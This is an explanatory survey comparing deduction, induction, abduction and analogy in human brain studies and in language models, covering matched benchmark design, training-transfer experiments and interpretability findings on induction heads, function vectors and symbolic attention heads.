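Seventeen people did an induction task. They saw a rule turn one list of digits into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], and tried to work out the rule by predicting the result for new lists. After eight problems the experimenters revealed the rule, and the participants applied it to two more lists. For deduction, 23 people judged short arguments with premises such as "If the block is large, then it is not yellow". The easy arguments used modus ponens (the block is large, so it is not yellow), and the harder ones used modus tollens (the block is yellow, so it is not large).

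Kean and colleagues then examined the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that become active during many kinds of difficult task. Working out a rule produced more activity there than applying a known one (p < 0.001). Hard deductions produced no more activity there than easy ones (p > 0.48), even though people found them measurably harder. Other frontal and parietal areas responded more to the hard deductions.

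Language probably does not explain the result, even though the deduction problems were in words and the induction problems in digits. The brain's language areas responded no more to hard deductions than to easy ones. Two men with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, also did about as well on the induction task as 40 people without brain damage. One man worked out 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40. The tasks still differ in other ways. For example, the induction task requires people to produce a list, while the deduction task requires a verdict. Kean and colleagues leave open whether the split comes from the content of the problems or from the mental operations.

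The two comparisons also differ in what they contrast. Applying a known rule to a new list is deduction in Peirce's sense, since it goes from rule and case to result. The first comparison is therefore between induction and easy deduction, while the second is between hard and easy deduction.

Whether this is a double dissociation depends on the areas that responded to deduction. In an earlier study of 16 people, *Deductive and Inductive Processing Dissociate in the Human Brain*, Kean, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2024) found two left frontal regions that responded to hard deductions and only weakly to induction. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of Thought is not Language*, described the two kinds of reasoning as "at least partially dissociable". But a 2025 preprint from the same group, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, reports a frontal network,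 separate from the multiple demand network, that responds robustly to both deduction and induction. The network also responds to visual pattern puzzles and to multiplication and division.

| Network | Induction | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple demand network | Responds | No extra response to harder problems |
| Frontal network for abstract reasoning | Responds | Responds |

These findings are compatible. Induction engages both networks, while deduction engages only the frontal one, which is a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also need a region that deduction engages and induction does not. The preprint reported that the 2024 regions, which had looked like candidates, also respond strongly to induction.

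The overlap may come from the task, since finding a rule by trial and error almost inevitably involves some deduction. Someone who suspects that the rule is "reverse the list" can work out what the next output should be, see that the actual output is different, and reject the guess. This is modus tollens, which Kean, Tenenbaum and colleagues describe as arguably the basic operation for eliminating any hypothesis.

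### Deduction may be several things

Deduction may itself be too broad a category. Oaksford describes a meta-analysis in which Jérôme Prado and colleagues compared three forms of deductive argument across 28 brain-imaging studies. Arguments about categories ("all artists are beekeepers") most consistently activated the left inferior frontal gyrus and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. "If... then" arguments relied more on left parietal and medial frontal areas. Arguments about relations ("John is taller than Fred") activated parietal areas on both sides and part of the right frontal lobe. Prado and colleagues concluded that no single process underlies all three.

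If so, a comparison between one deduction task and one induction task may reflect those particular tasks more than the two kinds of reasoning. Kean and colleagues used "if... then" arguments, and their result may not extend to relational ones.

### Analogy and abduction

The best evidence on analogy comes from people with brain damage. In *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025) recruited 247 patients with damage to one side of the brain, mostly from strokes or tumours, and 81 healthy people for tests of analogy and deduction, though not all of them completed both. For analogy, participants chose which of two sets of coloured numbers followed the same abstract rule as a third set. For deduction, they judged relational arguments. For example, if Lucy is braver than Samantha and Samantha is braver than Rebecca, must Lucy be braver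 than Rebecca? In some of these questions, the premises did not settle the answer.

| Group | Analogy | Deduction, answer settled | Deduction, answer not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 79% | 85% | 76% |
| Left frontal damage | 73% | 79% | 66% |
| Right frontal damage | 63% | 75% | 48% |

Patients with right frontal damage did significantly worse than those with left frontal damage on analogy and on the unsettled deductions, but not on the settled ones. Mole and colleagues then mapped the damage associated with poor scores. For both tests it was in the right frontal lobe, although the area for deduction extended further forward. General impairment is an unlikely explanation, because in the same group of patients, poor scores on verbal fluency and on naming ink colours were associated with damage to the left frontal lobe.

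So analogy and deduction seem to depend on some of the same brain tissue. The maps also resembled the one for Raven's matrices, a standard test of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Mole and colleagues suggest that the tasks share a need to keep several new pieces of information in mind at once, which is common to more than one of the traditional types of reasoning. But the analogy and deduction tests were both about relations, so the overlap might not hold for deductions about categories.

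Researchers also dispute whether the analogy test measured the right thing. Earlier studies had linked analogy to an area at the very front of the brain, but the damage in this study was farther back. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* suggests the results may differ because the test mainly required people to recognise an analogy, not to use it to solve a new problem. Schaumann had to both recognise an analogy and use it in his work on meperidine.

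None of these studies provides comparable evidence for abduction. Singmann and Klauer counted it as part of induction, as psychologists often do. Kean and colleagues say that their induction comparison targets generating hypotheses as well as discovering rules, and some definitions count generating hypotheses as abduction. Some of the activity they attribute to induction could therefore belong to abduction. To separate the two, researchers would need one task in which people generalise from cases without having to explain anything, and another in which they explain a single surprising fact without generalising.

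## Designing tasks that differ only in the kind of reasoning

Some of the brain studies compared induction with deduction using materials that also differed in other ways, such as digits for one task and sentences for the other. Researchers who study language models can easily generate thousands of problems and change them one word at a time, so they have a better chance of separating the kind of reasoning from other differences between the tasks.

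### Borrowed benchmarks and generated problems

The quickest approach is to use one published benchmark for each kind of reasoning, where a benchmark is a set of test problems with an answer key. Many of these problems describe realistic situations, and researchers have reported scores on them. *Towards LogiGLUE* (2023) combined 24 such datasets covering deduction, induction and abduction.

Benchmarks from different sources also differ in topic, length, vocabulary and the number of answer options. If every deduction question comes from one benchmark and every abduction question from another, an apparent difference between the two kinds of reasoning could instead reflect a difference between the sources. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem with a linear probe in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. Raw scores are hard to compare too, since guessing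 produces higher scores on questions with two options than on questions with four. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, add that benchmarks about explaining everyday events also test whether a model knows the relevant facts.

The kind of reasoning that models do best depends on the benchmarks. *Towards LogiGLUE* reported that models were best at abduction, but Salimi and colleagues cite another evaluation in which models did well at deduction but often did poorly at abduction.

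Alternatively, researchers can generate matched problems, in which the deduction, induction and abduction items all use the same rule, case and result. Invented words keep the model from relying on memorized answers or on plausibility. But such problems are short and artificial, so a model may solve them with a mechanism it rarely uses on ordinary text.

### A small matched set

Peirce's scheme lets a researcher build a task for each kind of reasoning from the same three sentences: the rule "All morps are fents", the case "Tavi is a morp" and the result "Tavi is a fent". Each kind of task leaves out a different sentence.

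| Kind of reasoning | Premises | Missing sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All morps are fents. Tavi is a morp. | Tavi is a fent. |
| Induction | Tavi is a morp. Tavi is a fent. | All morps are fents. |
| Abduction | All morps are fents. Tavi is a fent. | Tavi is a morp. |

Every sentence has four words, and the whole set uses one name and two invented nouns. The layout and the number of premises also stay the same. The answer options would ideally be the missing sentence, its negation and "neither", with "neither" correct for some problems. If the researcher offered all three sentences instead, the model could pick whichever one was not among the premises, without any reasoning.

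Other features are hard to hold constant. The word "all" appears in the premises for deduction and abduction but only in the answer for induction, so an attention head that attends to "all" could seem selective for a kind of reasoning. It would help a little to add deductions with general conclusions, such as "All morps are fents, and all fents are glims, so all morps are glims." Having "all" in the answer would then no longer identify induction, but its absence from the premises still would.

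A single morp is also poor evidence about all morps. The researcher could use six sentences to describe three morps that are all fents. An abduction can also have six sentences: three rules stating that all morps are fents, glims and dobs, and three observations that Tavi is a fent, a glim and a dob. But then the induction mentions three individuals and two categories, while the abduction mentions one individual and four categories.

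The wording of the question is also a problem. "What must be true?" has no good answer for the abduction item, and "What would explain this?" is an odd way to ask for a deduction. A neutral question, such as "Which statement do the premises best support?", doesn't reveal the kind of reasoning, but then the researcher can't be sure that the model is using the intended kind.

Certainty is part of what distinguishes deduction from induction and abduction. Salimi and colleagues compare the three kinds on whether new information can overturn a conclusion and whether the conclusion goes beyond the premises. Deduction differs from the other two on both properties, so a component that tracks certainty might be a real part of how a model handles deduction, whereas one that tracks the word "all" would only reflect how the test was worded. Induction and abduction match on both properties, so neither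 property could explain a difference between them.

A problem can be hard to classify even when its words are invented. *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* (2023) includes an "inductive" item made of random strings. Two individuals belong to the same group, one of them has a property, and the model must say what property the other has. The answer goes from one case to another without stating a rule, so one could just as well call it an analogy.

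### InAbHyD, a generated benchmark

Sun and Saparov built a larger set of this type, called InAbHyD, with more than 2,000 problems about induction and abduction. For each problem, a program builds a small world from a tree of categories, where one category belongs to another just as ragdolls are cats and cats are felines. The program gives each category some members and properties. The categories have made-up names such as "wumpus", but the members have ordinary names and the properties are ordinary adjectives. The program then hides one or more facts and lists observations that they would explain, and the model has to work out what the hidden facts are.

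Sun and Saparov classify a problem as inductive if the hidden fact is a property of a category (all cats are cute) and as abductive if it places an individual in a category (Amy is a cat). If the hidden fact links two categories (all cats are felines), they classify the problem as both.

That last label is questionable. In the simplest problems, the model learns either that three cats are cute or that three cats are felines, and infers that the same is true of all cats. Both inferences have the same logical form. Sun and Saparov say that one can view a parent category as a special property, and they saw similar trends in the scores for both. By their labels, the induction item about morps and fents would also be abductive.

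Several answers can explain the same observations, so the benchmark has more than one measure of success. An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation and strongly correct if it matches the hidden facts exactly. A third measure rewards simplicity:

quality = (average uses per hypothesis in the model's answer) / (average uses per hypothesis in the intended answer)

A "use" is one appearance of a hypothesis in the explanation of an observation. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores zero. In one example, the intended answer has three hypotheses with three uses each, for an average of 3. Another answer replaces "All rodents are mammals" with separate statements about rats and squirrels, and adds an unnecessary one about cats. Its five hypotheses have ten uses in total, for an average of 2, so its quality is 2/3, the ratio of the two averages.

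The models that Sun and Saparov compared all scored above 80 per cent on every type of problem when there was one hidden fact and the tree was one level high. Scores fell unevenly on taller trees. On trees four levels high, Google's Gemma3-27B gave weakly correct answers to nearly half of the problems about membership and only about a tenth of those about links between categories. Sun and Saparov suggest that a model can solve a membership problem by searching for any category with the right property, without understanding the tree. A gap between "abduction" and "induction" on tall trees may reflect how much of the tree the model has to use. Newer models would presumably score higher, but the warning about the design would still apply.

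InAbHyD has no deduction problems, but they would be easy to add. The program could reveal the hidden fact and ask whether one of the observations follows from it.

### Why everyday questions mix the kinds

In an example from Sun and Saparov, Amy and Sam have a skin rash and leg pain, and doctors have diagnosed both with a new virus. Tom has the same symptoms. A person can infer by induction that the virus causes a rash and leg pain, then by abduction that Tom has the virus. Or they might reach the same conclusion by analogy, because Tom resembles Amy and Sam, without forming a rule about the virus.

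Such reasoning often involves deduction too, as when people find a rule by trial and error. Salimi and colleagues note that deduction can also serve to check hypotheses in abduction. If ablating an attention head makes a model fail the question about Tom, researchers cannot tell from the failure alone which step the head supported. They therefore need simple problems that isolate one step, even though people rarely ask such questions.

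### The same premises with different instructions

The most closely matched tasks for two kinds of reasoning come from Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*. They combined eight patterns of premises with 27 sets of words to make 216 problems, and gave each problem to the models once as a deduction and once as an abduction. One pair of premises was "All things that were in the bag are white" and "These balls are white". As an abduction, the right answer is that the balls were in the bag, because that would explain their colour. As a deduction, the right answer is "neither", because white balls can come from elsewhere. In each of the eight patterns, "neither" is the right answer to exactly one of the two tasks.

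GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3 all did worse at abduction, with or without worked examples in the prompt. The two strongest models, both now old, scored as follows.

| Model | Examples in prompt | Deduction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 72% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | Eight | 96% | 29% |
| Llama-3-70B | None | 53% | 37% |
| Llama-3-70B | Eight | 85% | 75% |

Without examples, GPT-4 did worse at abduction than at deduction mainly because of the problems whose correct answer was "neither". There were 108 of these in each task, and GPT-4 got 48 right in deduction and none in abduction. On the other 108 problems, it got all the deductions and 90 of the abductions right. The "neither" problems therefore account for 48 of the 66 extra correct answers in deduction. A bias against answering that no explanation is good enough is different from an inability to find explanations, much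 as a person's threshold for saying yes is different from how well they evaluate an argument.

Abe and colleagues also scored GPT-4's answers to the abduction task against the deductive answer key. The answers matched the deductive key 52 per cent of the time and the abductive key 42 per cent. GPT-4 may have been partly treating the abduction problems as deductions. If so, its internal activity during the task would be a poor guide to abduction.

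Even this design leaves some differences between the tasks. Excluding problems whose answer was "neither", the answer was affirmative in 81 of 108 abductions but only 27 of 108 deductions. The real-world vocabulary also let beliefs interfere, and GPT-4 did worse in both tasks when a premise contradicted common sense. The prompts also used different instructions and labels for the two tasks. A researcher could put the instruction after the premises. Because attention heads cannot use later tokens, the model's internal vectors for the premises would be identical in both tasks, and any difference would have to begin at the instruction. However, the model would have to process the premises before it received the instruction.

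### Stating a rule and using it

In *An Incomplete Loop*, Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024) kept the problem the same and changed what they told the model. In one of their three domains, the problem was a linear function such as 20x − 13. For instruction following, the model received the function and applied it to a new number. For few-shot prompting, it received five pairs of inputs and outputs and predicted the output for a new input. For instruction inference, it used the pairs to write down a function and then applied it. The other domains were an invented language of colour words and translation to and from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers.

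Giving GPT-4-turbo the true function raised its accuracy from 30 to 96 per cent. Writing its own function first also helped. Instruction inference often helped with the colour language but usually did not improve translation. Liu and colleagues then examined whether GPT-3.5-turbo predicted outputs better when it could also state the right function, and found almost no correlation (0.0013). They described the overall pattern as a strong dissociation between types of reasoning.

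Whether this is a dissociation between deduction, induction and abduction depends on the labels Liu and colleagues chose. The labels would be different under Peirce's 1878 scheme.

| Procedure | Label in Liu and colleagues | Closest match in Peirce's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Deduction | Deduction |
| Few-shot prompting | Induction | None, since the model goes from cases to a new case |
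| Instruction inference | Abduction | Induction to find the rule, then deduction to apply it |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about the border between induction and abduction, and that other researchers have called similar procedures inductive. They prefer "abductive" because the model proposes and compares several hypotheses. In *LogiDynamics*, which uses analogy problems, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues instead group abduction with deduction as slower "System 2" inference and treat induction as fast "System 1" inference.

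The near-zero correlation holds whatever the two tasks are called. It suggests that GPT-3.5-turbo's success at predicting outputs did not depend on being able to state the function. This is useful evidence about explicit and implicit rules, but weaker evidence about induction and abduction, especially since one task required a number and the other a formula.

### Training on one kind and testing on another

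If two kinds of reasoning share a mechanism, practice at one might improve the other. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* by training models on one kind at a time. The deduction task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The induction task was to continue a sequence of numbers. The abduction task was to work backwards through a set of formulas to find which starting facts would make a goal true.

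Two larger "teacher" models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, wrote worked solutions. Cao and colleagues used the solutions to train two smaller "student" models by four methods, which gave 16 combinations of teacher, student and method for each kind of reasoning.

Gains from training on deduction carried over to other kinds of reasoning most often, in 12 of the 16 combinations, with induction and abduction each improving in nine. Training on induction was followed by gains in other kinds in seven. Training on abduction improved deduction in only four and induction in five. On more realistic problems in ordinary language, the order was the same but the differences were small. The Qwen student's best average scores were 70.1 per cent after training on deduction, 69.5 after induction and 69.3 after abduction. Surprisingly, training on abduction gave the worst results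 on a set of detective puzzles.

Poor teaching may explain part of this. The Llama teacher solved only 16 per cent of the abduction test problems, against 33 per cent for deduction and 55 per cent for induction, and Cao and colleagues did not remove wrong solutions from the training data. The Qwen student got worse in 43 of 48 comparisons after learning from the Llama teacher. If a student learns little from bad examples of abduction, we can't tell from that whether abduction has its own mechanism.

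Cao and colleagues also use only one task for each kind of reasoning, as they acknowledge, and the labels are debatable. The deduction and abduction tasks both involve searching for truth values that make something true, and neither resembles drawing a conclusion about Tavi from two premises. The induction task uses numbers instead of logical formulas, so format varies with the kind of reasoning here too.

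Even with perfect teaching and matched tasks, transfer would be weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Training on deduction could teach a model to keep track of its steps in long problems, check its answer, or present it in the required form. Any of these skills would raise scores on abduction, even if the model used different mechanisms for the central steps of deduction and abduction. Deduction could also help because it is one step in abduction, which would explain why the benefit is greater in one direction.

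Failure to transfer is also weak evidence for separate mechanisms. Two tasks might share a mechanism that already works well but have errors that come from different steps before or after it. Training on one task would then improve the step that task needs without helping the other task. A student might also learn to use the shared mechanism only on problems with the symbols used in training, or lose some other ability during training.

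Such an experiment would be more informative if it included a second task for each kind of reasoning. Researchers could then check whether training on one deduction task improves performance on another deduction task more than on abduction. The experiment should also include a comparison group of students trained on equally long worked solutions to problems that have little to do with any of these kinds of reasoning, such as sorting lists. If those students improved at abduction as much as the students trained on deduction did, the benefit would probably have come from practice at long, careful work.

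## Mechanisms found in induction, analogy and abduction tasks

Training experiments can suggest that two kinds of reasoning have something in common, but they don't show what it is. To find out, researchers have to trace what a model does while it solves a problem. They have done this in detail for tasks where the model picks up a pattern from examples, in less detail for analogies, and hardly at all for abduction.

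### How an induction head works

The best-understood of these mechanisms lets a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in its input. Suppose the input is "red cup blue pen red", with one token per word. "Cup" came after the first "red", so it is a reasonable prediction for the next word. Two attention heads in different layers can produce this prediction.

The head in the earlier layer is called a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the previous token and adds that token's identity to the running vector. Each vector then holds the identities of both its own token and the one before it.

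| Position | Token | Token before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none |
| 2 | cup | red |
| 3 | blue | cup |
| 4 | pen | blue |
| 5 | red | pen |

The head in the later layer is the induction head. At position 5, its query comes from the current token, "red", and its keys come from the last column of the table. Only position 2 has "red" in that column, so that position gets nearly all the attention weight. The head then copies its token, "cup", into the vector at position 5, which raises the score for "cup".

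This takes two layers because an earlier head has to put information about position 1 into the key at position 2. The particular words don't matter. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* that the same mechanism completes "a b … a" with "b" and "u v … u" with "v".

To find induction heads, researchers give a model a list of random tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they measure how much a head attends to the token that followed it in the first copy. The average is the head's induction score. Because the tokens are random, the model can't use ordinary language patterns to predict them.

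### Why an induction head does not perform induction

In Peirce's sense, induction goes from cases to a rule. An induction head finds an earlier case and copies part of it without forming a rule. It would copy "cup" even if "cup" had followed "red" by coincidence. The head does rely on a general principle, that whatever followed a token before will follow it again, but training built this principle into the weights, so the model doesn't infer it from the text. The head's operation could even be described as deduction, which in Peirce's terms applies a rule to a case.

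The mechanism looks more like induction when the evidence is mixed. In the sequence "bean white bean white bean black bean", three tokens follow "bean", and all three match the query equally well. If the head gives them equal weight, it copies a mixture that is two-thirds "white" and one-third "black", which matches the proportions in the sample. But the black bean only reduces the share of "white". It can't refute the claim that all the beans are white, because nothing in the circuit represents that claim.

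*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025), by Geerts, Liu and colleagues, illustrates how little such copying generalises. They trained a small transformer with two attention layers on ranked lists of seven images. Each prompt gave the order of every pair of neighbours in the list (A ranks above B, B above C, and so on) and then asked about one of those pairs. The model developed previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, and learned to answer almost perfectly. But when asked about images further apart, such as B and D, it did no better than chance unless the pair included the first or last image in the list. Those two images are easy because each always ranks on the same side of its only neighbour.

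Copying was enough to answer every training question. A model with the same design that was first trained to fit linear relationships did infer the order of distant pairs, and it had no clear induction heads.

The name "induction head" reflects a looser use of the word "induction" in machine learning. Musat and colleagues describe inductive abilities as recognising patterns, inferring rules and reasoning abstractly from the context. Their "inductive" tasks include following a chain of associations. Given "Tavi morp", "morp fent" and then "Tavi", a model looks up "morp" and then "fent". If these pairs stood for "Tavi is a morp" and "All morps are fents", a logician would call this deduction.

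### Which heads drive learning from examples

Language models can often work out a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", a competent model will continue with "slow". An induction head helps little here, because "fast" has not appeared earlier in the prompt, so there is no earlier continuation to copy.

Researchers nevertheless long regarded induction heads as the main mechanism behind this ability. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, trace the idea to a 2022 study by Catherine Olsson and colleagues of small models with one to three attention layers. During training, induction heads appeared at the same time as the models improved at what Olsson and colleagues called in-context learning, and ablating the heads undid some of the improvement. But they measured in-context learning by how much better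 a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This shows how much the model benefits from having more preceding text, which is different from learning a task from examples.

The rival explanation involves function vectors, which are compact internal representations of a task, such as "give the opposite", that certain attention heads produce from the examples in the prompt. Adding a function vector to the model's internal vectors can make the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples. To find the responsible heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "short". They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled examples of the same task. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's function vector score.

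In seven of 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2 per cent of attention heads by induction score included none of the top 2 per cent by function vector score. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. However, heads that scored very high on one measure also tended to score well above average on the other, so ablating the best induction heads also removes some of the function vector mechanism.

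To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, and then did the reverse. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten solved examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads lowered it a lot. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, however, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models.

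The two mechanisms may have a common origin. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads began with high induction scores that later declined, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract mechanism, though they also consider that these heads may continue to perform both functions.

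Function vectors are closer to induction in Peirce's sense, because several cases together determine something general that the model then applies to a new case. A function vector need not be a rule that the model can state. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo's success at predicting a function's outputs was unrelated to its ability to write the function down. Function vectors or a similar mechanism could explain this result, but the researchers did not look inside the model.

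### How Llama-3.1 70B follows an abstract rule

The most detailed account of a model inferring a rule comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each of their problems follows one of two rules. Under the ABA rule, the third item repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. The model sees two complete examples and has to finish a third. They used random tokens from the model's vocabulary, but made-up words are easier to read:

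- dax wug dax
- fep lom fep
- zib tok …

The answer is "zib". An ordinary induction head can't produce it, because "zib" and "tok" have not appeared before. Llama-3.1 70B, a model from Meta with 80 layers, got 95 per cent of these problems right.

Yang and colleagues proposed that it does so in three stages, each with its own type of attention head.

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads work out the role of each item. At the second "dax", such a head notices the match with the first item and records something like "this is an A". It passes on the matching item's position within the example and largely ignores which word it is.
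2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads predict the role of the missing item. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the last item of each complete example. Both are A's, so the next item should be an A.
3. In the later layers, retrieval heads turn the role back into a word. They look for the A in the unfinished example and copy "zib".

To test this, they used activation patching with sets of prompts like these.

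| Prompt | Examples | Unfinished example | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dax wug dax, fep lom fep | zib tok … | ABA | zib |
| 2 | wug dax dax, lom fep fep | tok zib … | ABB | zib |
| 3 | dax wug dax, fep lom fep | tok zib … | ABA | tok |

Prompts 1 and 2 have the same answer but different rules. If a head represents the word "zib", copying its output from prompt 2 into prompt 1 should change nothing. If it represents the role of the missing item, the copy should make the model apply the ABB rule to prompt 1 and answer "tok". Prompts 1 and 3 have the same rule but different answers, so copying a head's output between them should change the model's answer only if the head represents the word itself.

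They scored each head by how far patching moved the model towards the new answer:

effect = (score for "tok" − score for "zib", after patching) − (score for "tok" − score for "zib", before patching)

For example, if patching changed the scores for "tok" and "zib" from 8 and 12 to 9 and 10, the effect would be −1 − (−4) = 3, even though "zib" would still have the higher score.

The results fitted the three stages. Patching the role had an effect in early layers at the last item of each complete example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Patching the word had an effect in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. A small share of the model's heads produced each effect, and these heads attended mostly to the positions that the hypothesis predicted.

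Yang and colleagues ablated heads one after another, starting with those that had the largest effects. For all three types of head, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all the model's heads to get the same result. They ran the ablations only on ABA and ABB problems, so the results show that the heads are necessary for this task, but not that they are selective for it.

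Yang and colleagues describe the patching design as a double dissociation between roles and words. The results are good evidence that the model handles roles and words separately, but both belong to the same task, so the results don't show that the model handles different kinds of reasoning separately.

The researchers call the roles "symbols" because the same role can stand for any word. As evidence, they trained a linear probe to tell A from B using the outputs of the first two types of head, and it was still more than 98 per cent accurate on problems with entirely different words. But the outputs also retained some information about the particular words, so the model may only approximate symbolic processing. In addition, the rules in these problems are written as ABA or ABB, so A is always the first word in an example. The model might therefore be working out which position to copy from,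 which is a simpler description of much the same steps.

The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors. Across all the heads in the model, symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.86 with function vector scores, but only 0.11 with ordinary induction scores. This agrees with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that copying heads contribute little to learning from examples.

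Yang and colleagues also looked for the three types of head in 12 other models. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models had them and solved the task almost perfectly when given ten examples. The older GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. But scale may not be essential. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a two-layer model can learn an abstract template when trained on sequences that follow such templates.

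The examples in a prompt may mainly activate a mechanism that the model already has. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, followed the three stages in three model families as the number of examples increased. The circuit was already working before the models became accurate, and individual heads contributed up to eight times as much with ten examples as with one. When Wessel patched internal values from runs with more examples into runs with none, accuracy rose from 1 to 56 per cent. Adding a strengthened function vector raised it to as much as 86 per cent, provided the retrieval stage was intact. The models therefore seem to use the examples to select a rule they can already follow, rather than discover a new one.

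### Whether the same heads solve analogies

The rule task could also count as analogy in Gentner's sense, because "dax wug dax" and "fep lom fep" share a relation but no words. Yang and colleagues call it rule induction, though they also applied the patching method to two tasks that psychologists would recognise as analogies.

The first task used strings of letters. If [i j k] becomes [i j l], then [w x y] should become [w x z], because the last letter moves one place forward in the alphabet. In other problems, the first letter moved one place back. The second task used pairs of words that were either synonyms, such as "courageous" and "brave", or antonyms, such as "fearful" and "brave". Llama-3.1 70B scored between 77 and 99 per cent on the four types of problem.

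The same three stages appeared in the same order in both tasks. The letter task also needed an extra step, because its answer contains a letter that is not in the unfinished example. The feed-forward layers seem to perform this step. Most of their effect came after that of the retrieval heads, which suggests that the model first retrieves "y" and then converts it to "z".

Yang and colleagues correlated the heads' scores on each pair of tasks to find out whether the same heads were important in both. A correlation of 1 would mean that the heads' importance followed the same pattern in both tasks, and 0 would mean no relationship.

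| Type of head | Rules and letter analogies | Letter and word analogies | Rules and word analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Retrieval | 0.43 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

For all three types of head, the letter analogies were more like the rule task than like the word analogies. If analogy had its own set of heads, the two analogy tasks should resemble each other more than either resembles the rule task. The rule and letter tasks both use arbitrary material in which only the pattern matters, while the word task depends on knowing what the words mean. That difference predicts the correlations better than the division into induction and analogy does.

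Even within a single analogy task, the importance of individual heads could vary with the relation. Symbolic induction heads' scores on synonym problems correlated at −0.63 with their scores on antonym problems, so heads that mattered more for one relation tended to matter less for the other. The corresponding correlation was 0.57 between the two relations in the letter task and 0.54 between the two rules in the rule task.

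These figures come from one model and three tasks, and the patching procedures differed somewhat between tasks, which could have lowered the correlations. This limited evidence suggests that the rule task and the analogies share an algorithm, at least in outline. The heads that carry it out vary with the material and the relation.

### Extracting a relation and applying it

To solve an analogy, people have to find the relation between the first two terms and then apply it to the third. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models fail at the first step or the second. A typical problem was "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", with the answer "George Orwell".

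They tested Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. To exclude failures unrelated to analogy, they kept only problems where the model could say who wrote each book when asked directly. They also dropped any problem that the model could solve without seeing "Jane Austen", or without seeing the first pair, since it might just associate *1984* with Orwell. For each model, they then sampled 500 of the remaining problems that it got right and 500 that it got wrong.

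First, Lee and colleagues blocked the flow of information from particular words to the end of the prompt. Blocking "*Persuasion*" made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle-to-upper layers did much more damage. The model therefore seems to have combined the information about the first pair at "Jane Austen". On problems the model got wrong, its answers were also sensitive to information from the word "as".

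Next, they inserted each vector from those positions into a separate prompt designed to make the model put the vector's content into words. The vector for "Jane Austen" usually yielded facts about her, whether or not the model had solved the analogy. The relation "author of" was much easier to recover when the model had answered correctly.

Two attempts to repair the model's errors gave more direct evidence. For three relations, including "author of", the researchers took problems that the model had got wrong and replaced the first pair with one from a problem it had got right. If the model was failing to extract the relation, a pair that had worked before should help. Where the new pair didn't fix the answer, they copied the vector for the second term, such as "Jane Austen", to the position of "as" to help the relation reach the rest of the prompt.

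| Share of wrong answers fixed | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| By patching, out of the rest | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| In total | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble both finding the relation and applying it, whereas people mainly have trouble finding it and can then apply it fairly easily. The patching figures are for whichever combination of layers worked best, so they are somewhat high. A first pair that worked with one book as the third term may also fail to convey the relation with another, so some of the remaining errors may still be failures to find the relation.

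The second step may not be special to analogy. Once a model has the relation "author of" and the title *1984*, it has to recall the same fact it needs to complete "The author of *1984* is". Lee and colleagues didn't compare analogy with deduction or induction, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the first step is special to analogy either.

The same study also tested analogies between short stories. The model had to choose between a story with the same structure as the original and one that only used similar words. In layers 20 to 30 of Qwen2.5-14B, a linear probe told the two apart with an average accuracy of 82.9 per cent.

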